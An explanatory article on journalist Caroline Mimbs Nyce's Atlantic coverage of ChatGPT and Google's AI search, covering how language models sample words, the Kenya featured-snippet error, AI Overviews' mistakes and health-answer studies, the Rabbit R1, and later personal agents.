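# Caroline Mimbs Nyce's Atlantic coverage of ChatGPT and consumer chatbots, 2022–2024

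## Who is Caroline Mimbs Nyce, and what did she write about chatbots?

Caroline Mimbs Nyce is a journalist who covered consumer AI for The Atlantic in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that lets people converse with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment. Nyce wrote about these products as a user. She asked ChatGPT to plan her groceries and give her a drink recipe, and she asked Google simple questions of fact. She then took the results to academics and, in Google's case, to the company itself.

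Nyce does not appear to have specialised in AI earlier in her career. A biography from around 2022 at the Online News Association, a membership body for digital journalists, lists her as a senior associate editor at The Atlantic who wrote its flagship newsletter and advised on digital strategy. Before that she worked in audience engagement, where she trained colleagues in headline writing, social media, analytics and search engine optimisation (SEO), which means getting pages to rank high in Google's results. She had started out in the software industry, writing copy for Jira, a project-management program. By November 2023 she was a reporter at the magazine, according to *Emergent Mind in The Atlantic*, Matt Mazur's blog post about an article of hers that involved his website. Her SEO experience probably helped with that article, part of which concerns site owners' incentive to flood the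 web with AI-written pages.

Two of her articles from 2023 deal directly with chatbots and the text they produce:

- 18 April 2023, *You Should Ask a Chatbot to Make You a Drink*: ChatGPT fails at a grocery list and does well at cocktails, and Nyce uses the contrast to explain which jobs suit a language model.
- 6 November 2023, *AI Search Is Turning Into the Problem Everyone Worried About*: Google presents a chatbot's false statement about Kenya as an answer, while its own experimental AI tool makes fresh mistakes.

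In 2024, after both articles had appeared, The Atlantic signed a deal that let OpenAI train its models on the magazine's work for two years. The magazine's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, said in The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* that the deal would not affect the magazine's stories.

### What a chatbot does when it answers

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release and a hundred million a month within two months, according to Halpern's New Yorker essay *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (2023). Google soon released its own chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft built OpenAI's model into its search engine, Bing. By April 2023, when Nyce published her first article on chatbots, companies were already adding them to search, and many people were using them for the first time.

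Nyce begins her explanation of ChatGPT by noting that it had trouble with basic arithmetic, although people expect computers to be exact. "It may have read the encyclopedia, but it is not itself an encyclopedia," she wrote in The Atlantic. A language model stores a very large set of numbers rather than entries that a reader can look up. Its developers set these numbers by running the program over text and having it guess each next word. After each guess, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next word would have been a little more probable. Repeating this over a good part of the internet makes the program very good at continuing text. Much of what it can continue correctly is factual, because much of the text it was trained on was factual.

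To write an answer, the model takes the user's question as the text so far and assigns a probability to every word or fragment that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Kathleen Creel, a professor of philosophy and computer science at Northeastern University, gave Nyce an example in which one word might have a 60 percent chance of being a good next word, another 20 percent and a third 5 percent.

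Developers usually have the software draw each word at random rather than always take the 60 percent word, which would give much the same answer to the same question every time. They control the draw with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, Creel's first word is three times as likely as her second. At 0.5 it is nine times as likely, and at 2 only about 1.7 times. A low temperature gives safe, repetitive text, and a high one gives more varied text, some of it bad.

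Nyce illustrated the variety with the idiom "When it rains, it …". ChatGPT will finish it with "pours", but a user who presses for other options may get "drizzles" or "storms". The user's request changes the model's probabilities because it becomes part of the text the model is continuing, whereas temperature only changes how words are drawn from those probabilities.

Nyce makes a more important slip in the same passage when she contrasts the less obvious choices with results "based on what is most likely to be accurate". The model's probabilities reflect which words tend to follow which, not what is accurate, so a popular misconception can easily score higher than the truth. A few sentences earlier, she correctly describes the answers as highly probable given our language patterns. Daniel Rockmore, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, made the same point more bluntly when she interviewed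 him, saying that the program is "in the business of doing something that's super likely". Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT Can Create Unique Drink Recipes* (2023) repeats his remark in its summary of her article.

The distinction matters because it explains hallucination, the usual name for a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. Columbia Journalism Review describes it as the models' propensity "to simply invent results". The model produces true and false sentences by the same steps, none of which compares the sentence with the world. The word "hallucination" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the program normally perceives the world correctly and has malfunctioned. Removing the randomness would not help much. A model that always picks the most likely word will still produce a falsehood whenever that is the most likely continuation, and it will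 produce the same one every time.

Nyce also mentions the popular criticism that language models are "stochastic parrots", able to piece words together but ignorant of their meaning, and she traces it to the unlikely word choices that turn out wrong or offensive. That seems too quick, because whether a program grasps meaning depends on where its probabilities come from, not on whether it uses them to pick words at random. Her practical advice holds either way, since it rests only on the fact that a likely statement can be false.

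### From featured snippets to AI Overviews

Nyce's second article is about the space between Google's search bar and its list of links, where it was much less clear whether a chatbot was answering than when people use a chatbot directly.

For years Google has used that space for featured snippets, which are passages that an algorithm selects from websites and shows above the search results as answers, with links to the pages. A snippet can be wrong because the page itself is false, or because the passage is misleading on its own. Chirag Shah, a professor of information and computer science at the University of Washington, raised the second problem with Nyce, asking what happens if a snippet "is taken out of context". Both problems can occur without AI. In 2017, according to The Atlantic, the website The Outline found a snippet that called Barack Obama the king of America. ChatGPT added a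 large new supply of fluent, false text for the algorithm to copy, which is how the Kenya error happened.

In 2023 Google began testing the Search Generative Experience (SGE), in which a language model wrote a new answer to each query and displayed it above the search results. Only people who opted in through Google's "Labs" programme saw these answers, and Nyce was one of them. In May 2024 Google released AI-written search answers to the general public in the United States under the name AI Overviews, and users no longer had to opt in.

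These answers draw on more than the model's training. Google told Nyce that it used methods similar to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system runs a search and gives a language model text from some of the pages it found, along with the user's question. The model then writes its answer word by word, as ChatGPT does. Nyce describes RAG as an instruction to the bot to cross-check its answer with what others have published, "essentially helping it self-fact-check". This description is generous, because in the basic technique the documents arrive before the model writes, and no later step compares the finished answer with them. Good documents make a true answer more likely, but the model can still misread them, conflate two of them, or drop a qualification.

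Nyce came across a dropped qualification herself when she asked SGE why two celebrities were divorcing. It gave the couple's official statement, then stated as fact a rumour that the magazine Us Weekly had attributed to an anonymous source. SGE had correctly retrieved the rumour from the page but left out the sign that it was a rumour.

Errors of this kind are also harder to correct than a bad snippet. A snippet comes from one page, which its owner can change. Mazur took down one of his own pages after Google turned creative writing on it into health advice. An AI-written answer may combine several pages with what the model learned in training. Tech Policy Press points out that someone who finds a mistake in an AI Overview about, say, the rules of a public park has no ready way to correct it, even though the answer includes links. Its larger complaint is that such summaries replace a visible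 market of links with "a single, pre-digested verdict". Snippets had already done this to some extent, so the change is perhaps less abrupt than the phrase implies.

Within weeks of the public release, screenshots of absurd answers were circulating widely. In *AI Overviews*, its statement on the episode, Google said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some on dangerous subjects such as smoking while pregnant. It also conceded that "some odd, inaccurate or unhelpful AI Overviews certainly did show up", generally for queries that people rarely make. Its example was "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had searched for before the screenshots spread. Google said its system needed to get better at interpreting nonsensical questions and satirical web pages.

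AI Overviews have since become a routine part of search, though how often they appear depends on the type of query. eWeek's *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It* reports two studies from 2026. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that AI Overviews appeared for 13.7 percent of a sample of trending queries, but for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found them for 51.5 percent of queries meant to represent what real users type. The figure for questions is the most relevant to Nyce's reporting, because she typed questions. The first study also found that nearly 30 percent of the pages cited in AI Overviews were absent from the first page of ordinary results for the same query, so the feature does more than condense the links below it.

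Publishers have little say in this. According to The Ringer (2026), a site that wants to appear in Google's search results must also let the company feed the site's content to its AI system, Gemini, and some large publishers now talk openly of blocking Google altogether.

### How she tested them

Nyce asked small questions whose answers she could judge without help. She knew what she wanted from a grocery list, and anyone can check whether an African country begins with K. She also asked SGE who her husband was, because Google tended to suggest "Caroline Mimbs Nyce husband" when she began to type her name. She is not married. The tool replied that she was married to her uncle and linked to her grandfather's obituary. She opened the link and found no such claim in the obituary. Her check, which is easy to skip, showed that a citation beside an AI-written answer does not guarantee that the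 cited page supports it.

Nyce also looked for the tool's limits. When she asked SGE whether people should wear face masks, no answer appeared. Pandu Nayak, the Google vice president in charge of search quality, told her that the company did not let users trigger the feature on certain subjects where misinformation was likely. Her one query does not show which other subjects Google excluded.

Some stories began with Nyce's own tests, but according to Mazur, this one began when an editor at The Atlantic saw the Kenya answer and asked Nyce to look into it. Nyce checked that Google was still showing the answer, interviewed Mazur about the website where the text had first appeared, and questioned Nayak and Google's spokespeople. Their replies fill much of the article, including those she plainly doubts.

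This method is good at showing that a failure happens, and often how it happens, but much weaker at showing how frequently. A language model may answer the same question differently on another day, and a reporter tends to write up the answers that go wrong. This makes it hard to support the broadest claim in the November article, that Google's search engine "may be the least reliable it's ever been" for clear, accessible facts. The claim depends on comparing error rates across years, and Nyce had no rate for any of them. Measuring one would require asking the search engine a large, representative set of questions and grading every answer. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a professor of communication studies and computer science at Northwestern University, suggested to her that technology companies could publish roughly this kind of information themselves, on the quality of the facts their tools provide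 about important topics.

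## What did she find when she gave ChatGPT everyday tasks?

Nyce began her April 2023 article by describing how she gave ChatGPT links to some recipes and asked for a grocery list. It got the list wrong twice, once leaving out the pita. She complained to Derek Thompson, a colleague at The Atlantic who had written about the chatbot. According to Inquirer Technology, Thompson replied that he had been using it "in almost the reverse way," telling it what was in his pantry and asking for a cocktail. Nyce tried this and got a mocktail of seltzer and jalapeño, which she found refreshing.

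She concluded that ChatGPT was bad at gathering information from web pages and good at creative synthesis, or combining familiar things in new ways. A grocery list for a given set of recipes has one right answer, apart from the order of the items, while a request for a drink has many acceptable answers, and a program that produces likely text will come up with one fairly easily. Rockmore, the Dartmouth computer scientist, told her that a cocktail can be bad but "you kind of can't get a wrong cocktail".

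### Why randomness suits a cocktail better than a list

Creel's example of word probabilities shows how the same program could do well at one job and badly at the other. If her three words, at 60, 20 and 5 percent, are the only options and the temperature is set to 2, the software takes the square root of each probability, which gives 0.775, 0.447 and 0.224, and divides each by their total, 1.445. The first word's share is then 54 percent. The table gives the shares at three settings. These calculations are illustrative and are not Nyce's.

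| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 71% | 24% | 6% |
| 2 | 54% | 31% | 15% |

(The middle row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

If the three words are lime, mint and jalapeño in a drink recipe, all of them are acceptable, so a higher temperature does little harm and makes the recipe more surprising. Jalapeño appears in fewer than one drink in a hundred at a temperature of 0.5 and in about one in six at 2. But in a grocery list, perhaps only the first word is right. If ten items in a row have these odds, the chance of getting all ten right is 33 percent at 0.5, 3 percent at 1 and 0.2 percent at 2.

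The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, whom Nyce cites in The Atlantic, calls this built-in randomness "voodoo". The word is partly fair, because developers choose the temperature largely by trial and error. Nyce could not change the temperature in ChatGPT, so it presumably used the same setting for her groceries and her drink.

These odds are far too pessimistic, though, for a model whose prompt contains the recipe. If the recipe's text raises the chance of getting each ingredient right to 99.9 percent, the model will get all ten right about 99 percent of the time. Randomness causes serious errors in a list mainly when the model has little information to work from, and ChatGPT may have had almost none when Nyce used it.

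### Could ChatGPT open the links?

OpenAI announced a web-browsing plug-in for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, less than four weeks before Nyce's article appeared. At first, only a small number of people from a waiting list could use it, and OpenAI did not open browsing to all paying subscribers until mid-May. Unless Nyce had early access, her ChatGPT could not open a recipe link and would have processed it only as more text to continue.

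A recipe's web address often contains the name of the dish, which is enough for a language model to write a plausible shopping list without reading the page. The list would include the dish's usual ingredients but might easily miss something this particular cook serves with it, such as pita. A reader who noticed the omission in an otherwise mostly sensible list would probably assume that the program had read the page carelessly.

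Nyce's two tasks differed in two ways, so comparing them does not show which difference produced the result. The grocery list had one right answer, and it required information from pages that ChatGPT probably could not read. The drink had many acceptable answers, and her prompt included all the information it required. Repeating a task with one right answer, but supplying the missing text, would separate the two differences.

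The newsletter AI for Busy Parents describes nearly the same test. Its writer pasted an entire recipe into ChatGPT and asked for a grocery list organised by store section. He had a clean list in ten seconds, and his wife shopped from it without trouble. Android Authority also got detailed grocery lists from ChatGPT, but for seven recipes the chatbot had just suggested, so the ingredients were already in the conversation. Both are anecdotes, and both writers probably used later and better models than Nyce did. Still, their results agree, and the 2023 models could easily copy ingredients out of a text.

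The missing pages therefore explain the missing pita better than the number of right answers does. Nyce's rule still holds in a weaker form. When a model has to guess, the guess will do if many answers are acceptable, but it will usually be wrong if there is only one right answer. But her description of ChatGPT as a "dismal grocery shopper" blamed the wrong thing, and a reader who accepted it would have given up on a task that ChatGPT could probably have done if the missing pages had been pasted in.

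### How wrong can a cocktail be?

Other people's tests mostly support Rockmore's remark about drinks. Axelrad, a beer garden in Houston, asked ChatGPT and a bartender each to design a cocktail inspired by the video game *The Legend of Zelda*, and customers ranked the two equally. Inquirer Technology reports that ChatGPT's version of the bar's signature Blackberry Bramble Jam beat the original. Gizmodo got worse results when it asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard for drinks based on technology executives and mixed them all. The drinks ranged from "hilariously goofy to straight-up undrinkable", and one combined three liquors with a handful of pink Himalayan salt.

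Nyce's editor tried a harder test, giving ChatGPT a list of Aperol, half a beer, gin and a sack of frozen peas. It proposed a "Beer-Gin Spritz" with frozen peas as a garnish, for a "fun and unexpected touch". Inquirer Technology takes this as evidence that the bot could not understand why peas don't belong in a drink. A simpler reading is that the editor had asked for a drink made from those ingredients, and such requests are usually followed by a recipe, seldom by advice to leave an ingredient out.

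That habit of going along with the request can produce a dangerous drink. In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak 'n' Save offered an AI recipe generator for using up leftovers, and customers began typing in household products. FlowingData's *Supermarket provides AI-driven meal planner* (2023), quoting The Guardian, reports that one recipe was an "aromatic water mix" that would have given off chlorine gas. The chain then made shoppers choose ingredients from a fixed list, according to The Decoder, which also found that ordinary ChatGPT refused a request for a recipe with water, bleach and ammonia. The customers were trying to make the bot look bad, so the case indicates little about the risk to someone with limes and seltzer. It does show that Rockmore assumed the ingredients would be drinkable. Even ordinary ingredients could make an unsafe cocktail for someone with a nut allergy.

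Nyce also asked how far this sort of creativity goes. Giorgio Franceschelli, a PhD student in computer science and engineering at the University of Bologna, told her that ChatGPT could not achieve transformational creativity, "where ideas currently inconceivable are actually made true". The term comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguished it from combining familiar ideas and from exploring what existing rules allow. A jalapeño mocktail and a beer spritz with peas both combine familiar ideas. They are not much of a test of Franceschelli's claim about the chatbots of 2023, because nobody had asked ChatGPT for an inconceivable drink, and human bartenders hardly ever make one either.

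The ordinary kind of creativity turned out to have a commercial use. Starbucks brought drink recommendations to ChatGPT, and Fortune (2026) covered the backlash. The magazine notes that a simple latte can come in more than 300 billion versions, which makes choosing one about as forgiving a task as a language model could get. Placing the order is less forgiving because it has to match the version the customer chose.

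### The Rabbit R1

In 2024 Nyce tried the Rabbit R1, a device whose maker said it could place the order too. The start-up Rabbit sold the small orange box, which has a screen, a camera and a microphone, for $199 as an AI assistant. The owner would say what they wanted, and the R1 would operate the apps needed to do it. Rabbit took 20,000 advance orders within 48 hours of announcing the device, according to Tom's Guide, and held a launch party in New York on 23 April 2024. Inverse reported that the chief executive, Jesse Lyu, used the R1 there to order McDonald's through DoorDash, call an Uber and play music from Spotify.

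In *I Witnessed the Future of AI, and It's a Broken Toy*, Nyce found that the R1 often failed to do what its makers had promised, according to the summary at Best of AI. Rabbit had said that owners would be able to teach the device to use any app, but at launch it worked with four: Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney (Fortune, 2024). Nyce wrote that the R1 was "fueled more by hype than by a persuasive use case", since a smartphone could already do many of the same things, as quoted in Today in Tabs' *Rabbit, Run*. The newsletter added, more rudely, that the device usually failed when it tried to call an Uber or play a song.

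Its account of how the system worked suggests why. Rabbit advertised a "large action model" that would learn to use software by studying how people use it. In practice, the owner logged in to Uber or Spotify through a browser on one of Rabbit's remote servers, which kept the session open. Outsiders who got into such a server found Playwright, a tool programmers use to run a fixed series of clicks on a website, but no sign of the large action model. Rabbit's chief technology officer, Peiyuan Liao, publicly took credit for the Playwright system, and Today in Tabs understood the company to be saying that the model ran elsewhere and wrote the scripts. Whether a person or a model writes them, such scripts tend to break when a website changes, and each new app requires more of them.

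Lyu promised to fix the bugs. In City AM's *Rabbit R1 founder defends ‘unfinished’ AI gadget*, he pointed out that the first car was slower than a horse and the first iPhone had no app store, and he suggested that critics were holding a 17-person start-up to an unfair standard. The iPhone comparison is weak, because the first iPhone could make calls and browse the web at launch, whereas the R1's main selling point was using apps on the owner's behalf. On Hacker News, the user janalsncm opened a discussion by complaining about products sold on the promise of future features. Another reader objected that the article extrapolated from one bad experience with an experimental device to the future of AI. This is a fair criticism of the headline, but it applies less to the article's complaint about the product, since every buyer was limited to four apps.

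Rabbit added a "teach mode" in November 2024, seven months after the launch. Lyu told Lazzaro (2024) that by then teenagers were driving the product's use, some older people liked having one button to press, and doctors were using it to translate for patients. The company was still selling the R1 for $199 in September 2026, with a new operating system. Downes (2026), in *rabbit r1*, quotes a sales line from the company's website that offers "unlimited AI conversations, translation and voice recordings" but does not mention errands.

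With both the R1 and the grocery list, a language model could interpret the request well enough, but the connection between the model and the things it had to read or operate caused problems. Neither failure is much evidence of how a model would do with a working connection.

### Errands in late 2026

Large companies now sell that connection. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can shop, send emails and plan trips, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Within weeks it topped Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026). OpenAI followed at the end of the month with Dots, agents in the ChatGPT app. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (2026) lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among their jobs.

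Each Dot runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). This is a large change from both products Nyce tested. An agent with a browser can open the recipe itself, fill a shopping basket, and then compare the basket with the recipe. A grocery list still has one right answer, but that helps here because the agent has something definite to check against. Dent reported in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents on its $20 per month Plus* (2026) that OpenAI began testing Dots on its $20-a-month plan in November.

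Reviewers have been much kinder to these agents than they were to the R1. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, said he was slow to warm to AI but judged Muse "actually pretty good". The Week's *Muse* (2026) called it "genuinely impressive". Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, wrote that he used his Dot more and more in the days after the launch. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* reported that its reviewer's Dot had spotted something he had completely missed. Ordinary people now seem able to hand over errands that the R1 could not manage.

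How often the errands go right is harder to judge because these reviews, like Nyce's own tests, cover too few attempts. An error rate of one in fifty might not show up in a week of use, but it would matter a good deal to someone who let the agent spend money every day.

The British consumer organisation Which? has tested AI tools on a related task, recommending products, by comparing their suggestions with its own laboratory results. ChatGPT recommended a child car seat, the Joie Every Stage FX, that Which? had rated at 42 percent and flagged in a safety alert. The seat had passed the regulatory tests for sale but did poorly in a frontal-impact test that Which? ran at higher speeds and forces than the standard requires. As with cocktails, many choices of car seat are acceptable, but some are dangerous. Nyce noticed the missing pita because she knew what she was cooking, whereas a parent cannot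 find out which car seats are dangerous by trying them.

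## How did a chatbot's mistake become Google's answer?

The mistake at the centre of Nyce's November 2023 article was easy to spot, but it reached people who had never opened a chatbot. They typed a question about African countries into Google and saw a wrong answer, written by ChatGPT, at the top of the results page.

### The path of the Kenya error

In early 2023, Matt Mazur's website LearnGPT, later renamed Emergent Mind, published a ChatGPT reply stating that none of Africa's 54 recognised countries begins with K. According to the reply, the closest was Kenya, which "is actually spelled with a 'K' sound". Mazur says the example was meant to teach people not to trust ChatGPT blindly. Boing Boing's *Google returning AI nonsense in search highlights* describes the site as an example of how AI "can be made to hallucinate", so somebody may have coaxed ChatGPT into the mistake.

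Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages for its search engine, picked up the page. The snippet algorithm then selected this passage as the answer to searches such as "country in africa that starts with k". It is unclear why the algorithm selected this page over the many that get Kenya right, but the wording probably helped. ChatGPT's reply repeats most of the question and answers it in one sentence, whereas an ordinary list of African countries includes Kenya but may never mention the letter K. The snippet also left out the surrounding page, which had presented the reply as a sample of ChatGPT's output.

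In August 2023 a Bluesky user posted a screenshot of the answer. The technology site Futurism repeated the search and got the same result, as it reported in *Google's Search AI Is Absolutely Horrible at Geography* (2023). According to Mazur, another screenshot drew more than 133,000 likes on Twitter. He saw the snippet on only some of his own searches. On 26 October the journalist Christopher Ingraham shared it again, and his tweet had three million views by the following Monday.

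When Nyce tried the search, Google had stopped citing Emergent Mind but still gave the same answer. It now linked to Hacker News, a technology message board, where a user had quoted the text.

By then several people had criticized Mazur, and at least one had suggested that he take the page down. He refused because he thought it was Google's job to keep false information out of its answers. The switch to Hacker News supports his refusal, because if he had deleted the page in November, Google would still have had the copy it was already using.

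Nyce correctly reported that Mazur's post was an honest warning about ChatGPT and that Google was copying the chatbot's words without running the chatbot. Other accounts misplaced the blame. Futurism called the post "sleazy", and Columbia Journalism Review later wrote that Google's results were "powered by ChatGPT".

### Why Google left the answer up

Futurism had reported the false snippet long before Nyce did, but she explained why it was still there after more than two months of ridicule. Mazur wrote that he learned the reason from her article. Nayak, the Google vice president, told her that the company removes a snippet by hand if it breaks a policy, for example by containing hate speech. If a snippet is false but harmless, Google leaves it up and works on the algorithm that chose it. The Atlantic called this "a strategic choice, not an error".

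Nayak defended the policy by pointing to the scale of search. He said 15 percent of each day's queries are new to Google, so its staff cannot choose the answers by hand. That is a good reason not to check every answer in advance, but a much weaker reason to leave a famous mistake in place when Google already knew the query and the false text. Removing one snippet might have achieved little, because people phrase the question in many ways and the algorithm had already found a second copy of the text. But Google could have removed the snippet and worked on the algorithm as well.

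That work had been going on for a long time. Six years before the Kenya snippet, another had called Barack Obama the king of America, an error no chatbot can have caused. Two examples are too few to tell whether snippets became more accurate in between, but very obvious errors could still get through.

Nayak also said that Google keeps about 99 percent of spam out of its results and would fight AI-written spam as aggressively as any other. But if chatbots let spammers publish ten times as many pages and Google still stops 99 percent of them, ten times as many get through. The figure also has little bearing on the Kenya case, because Emergent Mind was not spam.

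Worse snippets from the same website turned up a week after Nyce's article. Full Fact's *Google snippets falsely claimed eating glass has health benefits* (2023) reports that when the British fact-checking organisation searched for those benefits on 13 and 14 November, Google showed one of two passages from Emergent Mind. One recommended glass for weight loss, and the other praised it as a source of silicon. Mazur told Full Fact that an early version of ChatGPT had written them after someone asked it to lie. ChatGPT refused when Full Fact tried the same prompts, but its earlier answers were still online for Google to copy.

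Google's policy covers dangerous or medically inaccurate snippets. Full Fact reported the problem to Google and contacted Mazur, who deleted the page. By 15 November both snippets seemed to be gone, but it is unclear whether Google removed them under its policy or its algorithm dropped them because the page no longer existed. The harmless Kenya snippet was still showing that day, as one would expect from Nayak's account.

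Google's featured snippets continued to copy AI-written text. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists a March 2025 case involving Amazon's automatic summary of customer reviews. The summary allegedly called Hitler's *Mein Kampf* "a true work of art", and Google's algorithm put that description in a snippet.

### When Google's own tool wrote the answer

Nyce treated SGE as a separate problem because it could write false statements of its own. Her first example was SGE's answer to the Kenya question, which said that no African country begins with K, although Kenya "starts with a 'K' sound". This example does not separate the two problems very well. Futurism had found in August that SGE cited Emergent Mind for almost the same words, so it had probably retrieved and paraphrased ChatGPT's mistake.

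Futurism's other tests are better evidence. When the site asked for North American countries that start with M, SGE listed Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis, El Salvador, Greenland, the United States and the District of Columbia. It linked to respectable sources, including Wikipedia and the US Geological Survey. It also included Kenya among the African countries that start with B. But it correctly listed the European countries that start with G and the Asian countries that start with C and J.

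Language models are prone to this kind of error because they process text as numbers representing words and word fragments rather than individual letters. A model must learn from other text that "Kenya" begins with K, and a reliable page about African geography may not help with that.

Google told Futurism that SGE's answers may sometimes "reflect inaccuracies that exist on the web at large", and used nearly the same phrase in its statement to Nyce. This explains the Kenya answer well enough, but not the list of M countries or the two other errors Nyce described. In its answer about the divorce of the singer Joe Jonas and the actor Sophie Turner, SGE attributed the anonymous rumour to Turner, who had said nothing like it in public. The obituary behind SGE's claim that Nyce was married may have listed both her and her uncle as relatives, in which case SGE mislabelled a man named there as her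 husband.

A Google representative called the husband question a "false premise" search, a type the algorithm is known to handle badly. The explanation is plausible, since ChatGPT's answer about the frozen peas had followed a false premise in much the same way. But it is a poor excuse, because Google's own search box had been suggesting the question.

### After the public release

Both kinds of error appeared on a larger scale when Google released AI Overviews in May 2024. One answer suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Fortune (2024) traced this suggestion to an apparent joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier in almost the same words. Other answers had no obvious source. One said that Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, graduated from college in 2005, and GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* reports another that said elephants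 have only two feet.

The New York Times repeated one example that Google called a fake, a social media user's claim about an answer to a search on depression. The newspaper had to correct the article, which is preserved in the AI Incident Database (2024).

Google moved faster than it had over Kenya. Before the end of the month, only one of six queries Google had used to promote the feature still produced an AI Overview, according to The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024). A question about coffee stains again returned an ordinary snippet, from a carpet-cleaning company. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, said the company had limited the use of satire and forum posts and made its health responses more careful. These were mostly changes to the system, which fit what Nayak had told Nyce about Google's approach. But Google had made more than a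 dozen of them in under three weeks, which suggests that it could change the algorithm quickly when it wanted to.

Despite the changes, an AI Overview in February 2025 cited an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) uses the case to argue that AI hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation, because the system has no beliefs and no intention to deceive. The bees are an awkward example, since a person invented them and the AI Overview only repeated the story. An answer from June 2025 may fit the argument better. According to the AI Incident Database, it reportedly named Airbus as the maker of the Boeing aircraft in the Air India Flight 171 crash.

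By April 2026, studies by The New York Times and the AI company Oumi had estimated how often such errors happened. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026) reports that about 9 to 15 percent of answers were incorrect or unsupported. Some of the unsupported answers may have been true, in which case the share of false answers would be lower. Still, one bad answer in ten would be a lot for a feature that appears above the results of the world's most popular search engine.

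Whether Google copies a mistake or writes it may also determine who is legally responsible for it. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects Google when it lists links to other people's pages. Columbia Journalism Review noted in 2024 that at least one legal expert thought AI-written answers might not get the same protection. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Google Liable for Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), a German court has since held Google directly liable after AI Overviews falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams, and rejected the argument that users were responsible for AI-generated content. If other courts agree, Google will find it harder to blame inaccuracies on the web.

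### Health questions

In 2023 Google did not let SGE answer questions on some subjects, and Nyce's question about face masks got no AI answer. A year later the company was much less cautious. For The Atlantic's *Google Is Playing a Dangerous Game With AI Search* (2024), the writer asked whether too much caffeine can kill and got four paragraphs citing five sources. Masks were a politically charged subject and caffeine is not, so these two searches do not prove that Google had lifted a general ban on health answers. But it was answering questions where a mistake could make someone ill. One answer circulating that month said chicken was safe to eat at 102 degrees, when the recommended temperature in the United States is 165 degrees Fahrenheit.

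Reid's changes came shortly afterwards, but problems continued. In January 2026 a Guardian investigation found that AI Overviews had included dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease, according to the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026). Stephen Buckle of the mental health charity Mind said that some summaries about eating disorders and psychosis offered "very dangerous advice". Futurism reported that the same question could produce completely different answers. Google replied that it invested heavily in the quality of AI Overviews, and The Guardian later reported that the company had removed them from some health searches.

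That summer, the children's safety group Common Sense Media also reported that Google's AI search features had failed to detect suicide risk and had treated symptoms of eating disorders as normal, according to the OECD's *Google Search AI Features Pose Harm to Children, Report Finds* (2026).

Going back to snippets would not obviously be safer. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared the two features on 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other 33 percent of the time. Only 11 percent of AI Overviews and 7 percent of snippets included medical safeguards.

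The most detailed measurement comes from Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?* In September 2026 they put 3,611 health questions to Google, taken from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each conversation. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4 percent of the questions, even after Google's removals in January.

A language model graded the answers against the physicians' schemes and gave them 38.2 percent of the available points. That score reflects omissions as well as errors, since the answers scored 54.2 percent on accuracy and only 21.6 percent on completeness. Some of the schemes also gave points for asking the user for more details, which a search summary is poorly placed to do, and the questions were unusually long for searches, with a median of 31 words. More worryingly, for questions where physicians had listed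 a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2 percent of the AI Overviews contained such a claim.

Google's ordinary results offered better sources. AI Overviews cited only 44.4 percent of the pages in the top five links, and they relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on academic and government sites. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7 percent of the statements that carried a citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the AI Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended. Nyce had found the same kind of mismatch in a harmless case involving her grandfather's obituary.

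However, the researchers found no relation between how well the cited pages supported an AI Overview and how accurate it was by the physicians' standards. A page can support a false statement, as Emergent Mind's page did for Kenya, and a model can make a true statement that isn't in its sources.

Some answers cited no sources. This was more common for questions that the researchers classed as high-risk, which include possible emergencies (17.6 percent of answers), than for low-risk ones (6.4 percent).

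## Do people check an AI answer before they believe it?

Google's defence of its wrong answers relied partly on readers checking them. After its AI tool wrongly said that Nyce was married to her uncle, a company representative told her that anyone hoping to date her would click the link and check. Nyce hoped that others would be as sceptical.

The academics she interviewed doubted that people check. Shah objected to how Google presents these answers, which he thought amounted to telling people, "You don't need to follow the sources." Diakopoulos said he started reading an AI-written result and stopped halfway when he remembered he couldn't trust it. His story supports both sides a little, since the format drew in an expert but he did stop.

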